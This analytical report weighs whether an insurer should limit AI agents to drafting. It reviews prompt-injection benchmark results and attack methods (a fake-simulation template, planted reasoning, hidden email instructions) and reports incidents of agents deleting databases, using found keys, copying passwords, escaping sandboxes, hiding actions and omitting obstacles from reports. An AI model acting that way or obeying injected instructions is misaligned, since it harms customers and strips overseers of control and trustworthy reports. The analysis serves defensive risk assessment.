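When the same handler reviews ten times as many letters in the same hours, eighty times as many errors reach customers. An agent that sent letters without review would send 20 wrong ones a day, so the rushed handler prevents a fifth of the harm for a full day's wages. Ten handlers would prevent nine-tenths of it, but employing them would remove much of the reason for having the agent. Review at a pace between these two is also expensive. Clinicians in a simulation cited by *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, and at that pace 400 drafts would occupy four and a half handlers.

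With a better model that got only 0.5% of drafts wrong, the rushed handler would let through just 1.6 errors a day, which might be fewer than handlers make when they write every letter themselves. But most of that improvement would come from the model, and the rule would still stop only one error in five. It could well stop fewer, because when only one draft in 200 is wrong, handlers have little reason to suspect any given one.

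### What to add to the rule

A drafting-only rule gives strong protection against actions nobody wanted but almost none against leaks. It prevents errors in content only when the reviewer catches them.

| Harm | What the rule does | What the insurer should add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays, sends or deletes on its own | Prevents it | Tests for tools with side effects |
| Private data leaks while the agent reads | Leaves it | Limits on reading and on outside connections |
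| A false summary leads to a wrong decision | Shifts it to the handler | Links to the source, and the original email for every refusal |
| A false letter reaches a customer | Shifts it to the handler | Sampling checks, and a cap on drafts per handler |

Limits on what the agent can read come first because no reviewer can make up for their absence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says an assistant that may "summarise approved documents" is less risky than one that may "access everything". The insurer's agent could open one claim at a time and see only that customer's file, with bank details in a separate system it can't reach. A successful attack would then expose one customer instead of thousands. The insurer should also block outside connections, but ReLeak is a reason not to rely on that alone. Copilot has ignored confidentiality labels, which is a reason to move confidential files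 out of the agent's reach instead of labelling them.

Source links, which take the handler from a sentence in the summary to the passage behind it, can help but can also backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

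When the AI was wrong, some physicians who had been right gave up their correct answer. They did so in 2 of 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, and in 15 of 23 where a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing but wrong sources may simply have been harder. Even so, a link seems to make a false statement more persuasive if the passage looks relevant. The insurer should keep the links, since they helped overall, but handlers can't tell from a link what the summary left out. Refusals are where a wrong decision hurts the customer most and where the Greek teachers deferred most to AI. For these, the handler should read the customer's email and decide before seeing the agent's view.

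Rejecting a draft should also take no more effort than sending it. A button that lets a reviewer pass a doubtful draft to a colleague, without having to rewrite it, would remove the incentive that Beck and colleagues identified.

The insurer can use sampling to check whether these measures are working, and Anthropic's experiment is easy to copy. The insurer would plant two wrong drafts a day in each handler's queue, with software that stops them from going out, and count how many the handler catches. After 20 working days, a handler who catches 90% will have found about 36 of 40, and one who catches 20% will have found about eight.

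Planted errors show only whether handlers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find other mistakes, a second handler could check eight randomly chosen letters each day after they have been sent, spending ten minutes on each. This would take 80 minutes a day and cover 160 letters a month. If 4% of letters were wrong, as in the rushed case, the chance of finding no errors in a month would be less than one in 600. An insurer that finds several errors should cut the number of drafts each handler receives until the count falls, even if that leaves the agent idle for part of the day.

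## How well current controls work on agents that act

Once the insurer lets its agent send letters and make payments, it needs another way to prevent the harms a drafting-only rule would have blocked. Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, in which instructions arrive in material the agent reads, such as emails and web pages. Some also run software that scans incoming material for such instructions or checks each action before the agent takes it. The insurer can add its own limits, such as a cap on payments. Most published measurements test developers' defences against prompt injection. Far fewer cover limits set by customers or harm that agents cause without an attacker.

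### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Perhaps the most informative public test is a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, with several developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

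In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of material the agent would read and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In about five out of six scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user.

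Unlike a fraudster writing to the insurer, the attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They didn't test longer exchanges, in which a fraudster could adjust each email to the agent's last reply.

The published rates count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals it, which makes them too low for some purposes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. If the insurer can't recall a payment, it loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it, so the 16% is the more relevant figure. Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that used business tools, as the claims agent would (4.82% of attempts), than against coding agents (2.51%).

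Attacks that work on one model often work on others, which should worry an industry in which many companies buy the same few models. Attackers used one template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and with small changes the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also reran the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A fraudster who finds an attack that works on one insurer's agent may therefore be able to use it on competitors' agents.

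### What developers report

The models in that competition date from 2025, and developers have since published figures for newer ones in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's browser test allows ten attack attempts in each of 129 web environments that the model never saw in training. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did what the attacker wanted in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and, according to VentureBeat, in 0.5% with them.

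In July, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and new results for older models. Auto mode, one of the safeguards, scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. The figures below are for models that reason before they act, and the safeguards are either full auto mode or the scan alone.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt, model alone | With safeguards |
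|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.08% (auto mode) |
| Claude Mythos 5, browser | 29.7% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% (scanning only) |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 0.25% (scanning only) |

The software around the model made more difference here than the new model did. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut successful attacks by a factor of about eight, while keeping Opus 4.8 and switching on auto mode cut them from about 400 in 1,290 attempts to one (0.08%). That rate differs from the 0.5% published in May, presumably because the safeguards had changed.

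This is good news for an insurer that uses Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat pointed out that Opus 4.8 came without safeguards when customers connected to it directly, so the figures in the middle column apply to an insurer that builds its agent on the bare model, unless it adds its own safeguards. That insurer also can't assume that a more powerful model will be harder to fool. Attackers succeeded about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against the less powerful Sonnet 5.

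The Decoder's headline about these results, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is premature. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but by the same reasoning as for the insurer's 3,000-claim trial, this shows with 95% confidence only that they would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic also chose the scenarios by hand, so nobody knows how closely they resemble a claims mailbox.

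OpenAI's results for its GPT-5.6 models vary with the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the top model, Sol, a perfect score against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Sol resisted 91% of stronger attacks delivered through search results and other tools. In August, OpenAI added results for GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), when GPT-Red hid instructions in material the agent read, it succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on the cheaper Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the smallest of the three. When it attacked Sol directly through the chat, it succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts.

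Those results put Luna slightly ahead of Sol. Gray Swan's newer test, which Anthropic ran for the Opus 5 card, reverses the order. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison, but it tested its own models without safeguards, while its rivals' models may have had theirs on. One test is still too little evidence for ranking models, and comparing one company's percentage with another's is even less reliable.

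OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A minimum price enforced by the till would have prevented the 50-cent sale, no matter how badly the model was fooled.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who learn

Gray Swan's newer test replays 1,130 attacks that had already worked on several models. Using the same attacks on every model makes them easier to compare, but the test quickly becomes outdated as developers learn to defend against those attacks and real attackers move on to others. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

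An adaptive attacker observes what the model does and changes the attack in response. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack plants fake reasoning so that the model will mistake it for its own. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on Sol.

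This is real progress, but it also means that the 3.77% comes from tests with an attacker Sol had practised against, and a different attacker might do better. Anthropic's coding test has a similar weakness, because its attacker learned on earlier models and then tried the same scenarios on Opus 5. In the computer-use test, the attacker learned directly on the test cases, which is closer to what a determined criminal would like to do. A real criminal usually can't practise on the insurer's own system without someone noticing, so in this respect the tests are harsher than real conditions.

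In the public trial most similar to a claims mailbox, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were typical of what the insurer would face, attacks would almost certainly succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts.

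These results probably aren't typical. Irarrázaval had told the assistant never to reveal passwords or run commands because of anything in an email. The insurer can't give its agent an equally simple rule, because a claims agent is supposed to pay people based on what they write. Opus 4.6 also did much worse when it operated a computer through the screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Willison finds the email result encouraging but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

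### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, regardless of earlier results. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's newer test, *p* is 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured figure is 2.0%.

Rounding alone doesn't explain the gap, which also appears in other models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an older Gray Swan test, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

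| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios are easier to break than others, and extra attempts on a scenario that has already been broken don't raise the count. For example, if 98 of 100 scenarios never fail and the other two fail on one attempt in ten, the average rate is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. After 15 attempts on each scenario, an attacker has a 79% chance of breaking each of the two weak ones, so the average rises to only 1.6%.

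When Opus 5 operated a computer without safeguards, Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of them were on the same task, which had a success rate of about one in 13.

The insurer runs only one mailbox, so the average across 14 tasks doesn't give its risk. If its setup resembles the thirteen strong tasks, a fraudster may never get in, but if it resembles the weak one, the fraudster has better than even odds after ten emails. The insurer can't tell from published averages which it has, so it needs to hire people to attack its own agent, with its own instructions and tools.

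Even a very low success rate matters when attackers send many emails. If the 0.2% did apply to every email independently, the fraudsters who send 400 forged invoices overnight would have a 55% chance of fooling the agent at least once. But that many forgeries would be conspicuous, and software that pauses the agent after a few suspicious emails would end most such attempts early. A test of the model alone doesn't measure how much this software protects the insurer. When Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks against its browser agent to 1.4% in 2025, it rightly said that even 1% is a "meaningful risk".

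### Deleted databases

Some of the most damaging known failures happened during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. According to Lemkin, the agent deleted a live database of business contacts after he had told it to make no more changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The agent could write to the live database, and only an instruction protected the data. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents work on from the live ones, which would have prevented the loss.

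PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent running on a Claude model ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the hosting company's system also let it delete data. The volume held both the live database and the backups. The hosting company later recovered the data.

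Limiting the key to the job PocketOS wanted it for, or delaying deletions before they took effect, would have prevented this. Both companies could have applied least privilege without waiting for AI research. But both accidents also happened because an agent chose a drastic fix nobody had asked for, and better models don't reliably prevent that.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, although it describes the absolute rate as low. In one case inside the company, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and began deleting files. It later reported that some unsaved work might have been lost. In another case, Sol copied stored passwords from one machine to another to keep a job running. OpenAI suspects that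 the model's greater persistence partly caused this behavior, but persistence also makes an agent useful for long jobs.

At the insurer, the equivalent would be an agent that can't find the claim number in a payment instruction and pays the closest match. A payment system that requires the claim, customer and account to match exactly would reject the payment. A human reviewer might also catch the substitution, although tired reviewers miss a lot.

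### Test models that reached real systems

The most dramatic failures of 2026 happened in tests. About 700 of OpenAI's test agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which led US banks to tighten their controls. The agents communicated with one another and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models also got into US federal agency websites and an Australian government portal for health statistics.

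Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. That is plausible, since the company had tested the models with fewer safeguards, but an attack is easier to stop once you know how it went. A more basic control would have been a test environment with no route to the internet.

A test model can do serious damage even without leaving the company. Yeni Şafak reports that an experimental version of GPT-6 Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and that staff didn't notice immediately. An administrator can often switch off the monitoring that would reveal the intrusion, so monitoring needs to run on systems the agent can't access. OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown for its models, Bensinger reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most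 advanced AI model yet* (2026).

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explains that testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

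| Incident | Test or ordinary use | Access that made it possible | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's customer, July 2025 | Ordinary use | Writing to the live database | Separate databases for agents |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Ordinary use | A key that could also delete data | A narrower key, and backups stored elsewhere |
| Virtual machines at OpenAI, 2026 | Ordinary use inside the company | Deleting machines the user hadn't named | A fixed list of machines for each job |
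| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test | A route out of the test environment | No connection to the internet |
| Outside systems at Anthropic, disclosed July to September 2026 | Test | An internet connection left open by mistake | A check of the connection before each test |

Advocates of speed can fairly object that these tests are weak evidence about office agents, because the developers had asked the models to attack computer systems and an insurer won't. But the tests also showed that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the best security engineers in the industry, were wrong about what their agents could reach from inside the companies' own test systems. The insurer's IT department is unlikely to do better the first time it connects an agent to the payment system.

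Agents have also acted recklessly outside these exercises. Anthropic caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get around network restrictions while the company's staff were using it for everyday work. An early version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to guess the password.

### Are newer models less reckless?

On one test, Anthropic's newer models break out of their sandbox, a closed-off environment, much less often than earlier ones. Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox and sets the models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they can solve only by escaping. Within a few months, the share of tasks in which they used passwords or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Claude Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking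 behavior* (2026).

But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any earlier Claude model, except its sister model Fable 5.2, to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, some of the improvement will disappear when it processes real claims, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

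The evidence on OpenAI's models is more mixed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to break security and safety restrictions. But Thanh Niên reports that Astra strayed from safety rules more often than Sol in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Different tests may well explain the disagreement, but a buyer can't tell which tests better resemble the work in its own office. OpenAI then withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't reliably stay within the scope and permissions it had been given.

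According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The insurer's agent, for example, could fail to open a plumber's invoice and estimate the amount without reporting the problem. A payment system that refuses any claim without a readable invoice would help with this, but defences against outside attackers would not.

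### What a low rate leaves out

One argument for restraint, that nobody can yet control an agent that reads strangers' emails, has become harder to defend. In two months, attackers' success rate against Anthropic's Opus models in the browser test fell from 31.5% to 3.7% without safeguards, and with auto mode none of 1,290 attempts on the newer model succeeded. An insurer that insists on waiting should say what result would change its mind. But these rates come from a test, so to estimate its losses the insurer would also need to know how often criminals will attack, how many of their attempts its other controls will stop, and how much a successful attack will cost.

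There is no public figure yet for how often agents cause rare, costly failures in ordinary work. News reports of deleted databases can't provide a rate because they don't count the agents that ran for months without an accident. Developers' tests do count every attempt, but nobody loses money when one fails. Anthropic's earlier study of nearly a million real tool calls found that about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible, but it didn't establish how many went wrong. Even if none did, 8,000 clean actions would rule out only failure rates above about one in 2,700. At that rate, an insurer making 100,000 payments a year could still have 37 serious errors.

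This gap weakens the case for full speed more than the case for restraint, because the people who need to know the rate are those who want to let agents take large, irreversible actions. It matters much less for small permissions such as refunds to the customer's original card, which can't reach a stranger even if every attack fools the agent. The insurer can test such a limit without trusting the model or the developer's figures, by ordering the software to pay a stranger and checking that it refuses.

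## How much output is lost by stopping at drafts

An organisation that limits agents to drafting loses the extra time they could save by acting as well. Suppose a burst-pipe claim takes one of the insurer's handlers 60 minutes: 20 for reading and writing, 30 for updating records and arranging the payment, and 10 for a phone call to the plumber. An agent that only drafts cuts the reading and writing to 4 minutes, which saves 27% of the total. An agent that can act also takes over the 30 minutes of records and payment, but the handler then spends 6 minutes checking its work, so the total saving is 67%.

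| Minutes per claim | No agent | Drafts only | Acting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Records and payment | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Calling the plumber | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking what the agent did | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 44 | 20 |

If 400 claims arrive each day and each handler works 400 minutes a day, the insurer needs 60 handlers without an agent, 44 with an agent that only drafts, and 20 with one that can act. With these invented numbers, the insurer needs 24 more handlers if it limits the agent to drafts.

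A better writing model can't close that gap, because the slowest step limits the total. Even if the agent read and wrote instantly, the claim would still take 40 minutes. With an acting agent, the phone call becomes the slowest step and takes half of the remaining time. Checking time matters just as much, because if checking took 30 minutes instead of 6, the acting agent would save no more time than the drafting agent.

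The table overstates the output lost under the drafting-only rule because it leaves out write staging, in which the agent fills in the claim record and payment form and a person releases them. If releasing them takes 3 minutes and checking still takes 6, a claim takes 23 minutes, only 3 more than with an acting agent. The acting agent saves much more time only if the insurer stops reviewing every claim. If handlers read and checked one claim in ten and left the rest to the agent, they would spend an average of 11 minutes per claim, 10 of them on the phone. Most of the lost output therefore comes from reviewing every claim rather than from having a person release the record and payment.

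### What drafts save

The largest randomised trial of drafting comes from the online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year in the job, over four weeks in early 2024. About half got an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Workers could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Across 2.56 million chats, access to the assistant cut the time taken to identify the problem by 8.2% but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often.

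The saving was small mostly because the assistant couldn't speed up the slowest step. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so doing it instantly would have saved less than 8%. Much of the remaining time went on getting approval for the solution from sellers or internal systems, which the assistant couldn't do. Workers also used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, but Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by only 4.2%. Two of the six authors work for Alibaba, though a company promoting its assistant would probably want to report a saving larger than 1.1%.

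Workers who had the best ratings before the trial did worse with the assistant, which the averages don't show. Their ratings fell, and slightly more of their customers had to come back. They seem to have switched between simultaneous chats more often and left customers waiting. An insurer that gives every handler the same drafting tool could therefore slow down its best people.

Drafts save much more when the slow part of a job is working out what to do. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), Bono, Cheng and Lozano gave 162 freelance administrators four tasks in a simulated company, such as finding gaps in the rules on who may log in. About half could see an agent's suggestions, and this group worked 43% faster at the same level of accuracy and scored 48% higher. The agent only made suggestions, so this gain comes from drafting, and it is larger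 than the insurer's 27%.

All three authors work for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The participants also had read-only access to the system, so nobody had to put a new rule into effect. The trial therefore can't show how much more an agent would have saved by making the changes itself.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks from their own professions, which they did either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Each task paid a fixed fee, so working faster raised their earnings per minute. Those without AI earned about $0.69 a minute across all tasks. AI raised earnings by $0.83 a minute on "non-agentic" tasks, such as writing an analytical report, and by $0.18 a minute on "agentic" tasks, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

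"Agentic" describes the tasks here and not the AI, so the result doesn't show that agents save little time. An agentic task needed several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 13 models were text chatbots with limited access to tools, so the person had to make the chart and send the email. The result shows that text alone doesn't help much with work that consists of actions. This slightly supports the case for agents that can act, since it suggests drafting leaves much of such work undone, but Merali didn't test whether such an agent would do better.

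### Work that nobody reviews

Another Microsoft trial comes closest to measuring how much output is lost by stopping at drafts, because it lets us compare both policies with the same agent and the same work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it thought malicious at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order without knowing that an agent had arranged them.

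Analysts who had the agent's verdicts but still reviewed every email took 51 seconds per email instead of 57, an 11% saving that could easily be due to chance. But the product Microsoft sells closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono calculated that under this policy, analysts would have caught 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. About four-fifths of that gain came from not having to open the harmless emails.

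The 6.5-fold gain is calculated for an agent that made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, but Microsoft's larger internal samples suggest it is less accurate than that. With a more realistic error rate, the gain falls to about five-fold. At that error rate, the analysts and the agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, while analysts working alone caught 79%, but the trial was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. A security manager might accept a possible drop in detection for a five-fold gain, but would want a much larger trial first.

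Bono also found that reviewing the "harmless" pile gave less protection than it seemed to, because analysts tended to agree with the agent even when it was wrong. If human review adds little, requiring it wastes people's time. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also follows from the insurer's example.

For the insurer, harmless mail is email that needs no decision, such as a duplicate or a thank-you note. If half the mailbox is like that, an agent allowed to file it saves half the reading without access to the payment system. A weekly search of the filed mail for claim numbers would take little effort and catch many of the real claims the agent filed by mistake.

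### Agents that do everything but the last step

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) describe an experiment in which 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank. Some worked in pairs, and others with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could send messages, write and edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones. It could not submit an advertisement, so it would have complied with a drafting-only rule.

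People working with the agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people paired with another human. Human partners split the credit for their output, so one person with the agent made about three-quarters as many advertisements as two people together. That is an impressive result for a drafting agent, since it did much of a second person's job. But nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the result doesn't show how much faster a person becomes by adding an agent.

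Raters preferred the text from human-agent teams and the pictures from human pairs. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where those from the two groups performed about equally well. The human-agent teams' advertisements were also more alike. The researchers work at universities, but they built the platform used in the experiment.

Letting the agent submit the advertisements would have saved the participants a few clicks. When the last step is this short, a drafting-only rule barely reduces output, provided people would have looked at each advertisement anyway.

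The most striking figures for acting agents come from Perplexity, an AI company that sells one. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared two of the company's products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that can write files, run code and use other services. They found 10,000 cases in which the same user had typed an almost identical request into both. Matching requests this way makes the comparison fairer, because people usually save harder jobs for the agent. They report that the average task took 269 minutes with Search and 36 with Computer, a saving of 87%.

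The 269 minutes is an estimate made without timing anyone. It comes from a list of the actions Computer took, with an assumed time for a person to do each one by hand, such as 15 minutes to write a file and 5 to run a command. This assumes that a person would have done the job the same way as the agent, though people often find a shorter route. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of measured computer time and a fixed allowance of 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the result. A language model separately estimated the human time at 227 minutes.

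Yang and colleagues tested how wrong these assumptions would have to be to reverse the result. The agent would still be faster on average if review took 20 times as long as they assumed, or if they had overstated the time for each manual action sixfold. The finding that the agent is faster is therefore fairly safe, even if the 87% figure isn't. But as the marketing news site PPC Land pointed out, three of the four authors work for Perplexity, and the study compared only Perplexity's own products. They measured quality by whether users complained or asked again, so a user who accepted a polished but wrong answer counted as satisfied.

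The bigger problem for the choice between drafting and acting is that the study counts writing a document as action, which a drafting-only rule allows. Only 7.9% of the agent's sessions connected to an outside service, although the agent could also act through a browser. So the 233 minutes saved mostly reflect the advantage of an agent that produces finished work over a search tool that doesn't. An insurer could get much of that advantage without letting its agent send anything or make payments.

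### More code, but not many more releases

Programmers have gone furthest in letting agents act, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, through interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer, to agents that work alone on an assigned task.

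Autocomplete, the nearest equivalent of drafting, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. The increase was 140% when developers had interactive agents as well, and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases, the finished versions developers publish for others to use, rose by only 10% with autocomplete and about 30% when developers also had interactive agents. MIT Sloan notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases.

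The estimated loss therefore depends heavily on the measure. A company that stopped at autocomplete would produce about 42% fewer commits and about 15% fewer releases than if it also used interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. In four app stores, they also found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first months.

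This was not a randomised trial, and developers who adopt new tools may have been about to work harder anyway, though the researchers checked for that in several ways. They relied partly on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells some of the tools. They also couldn't measure software quality directly. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, a 2026 study, suggests why that matters to whoever has to maintain the code later. It found that autonomous agents sped up work meaningfully only in projects new to AI, but made code more complex and triggered more warnings in every setting.

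Checking an agent's work can even take up all the time it saves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared people with agents on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. People who used AI for parts of their usual work were 24.3% more efficient. Those who handed whole tasks to it became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. Agents working alone finished at least 88% faster than people, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data. If the insurer's agent needed that much checking, its claims handlers would spend more than 30 minutes checking each claim, and the insurer would do better with drafts.

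### Drafting in government

Public offices mostly use AI for drafting, and much of their evidence on its benefits comes from asking staff how much time they save. Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months in late 2024. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. The trial had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had made the department more productive.

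The Pentagon has claimed much larger gains. In June 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said AI could take five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Another official, Jacob Glassman, had said that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to produce a report in about a week, and that it was the team's best in five years. The department didn't answer *Fortune*'s request for comment, and neither official published a comparison of the old and new reports.

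If the figure is right, drafting alone saves 97.5% of the time, and an agent that also acts could save little more. But Michael didn't say whether the five hours include checking the facts. If two people spent a week each on that, the total would be 85 hours and the saving would be 57.5%, which is still large. *Το Πεντάγωνο υπερηφανεύεται ότι χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report from hashmag.gr, says it is unclear how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of these reports. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

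The time saved would also be small relative to the department's workforce. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If each took 200 hours and AI saved 195 of those hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 150 full-time staff. The department employs about 3.5 million people, according to Rogelberg. But Congress uses the reports to supervise the military, so an unnoticed error in one can do more harm than a clumsy paragraph in an internal memo.

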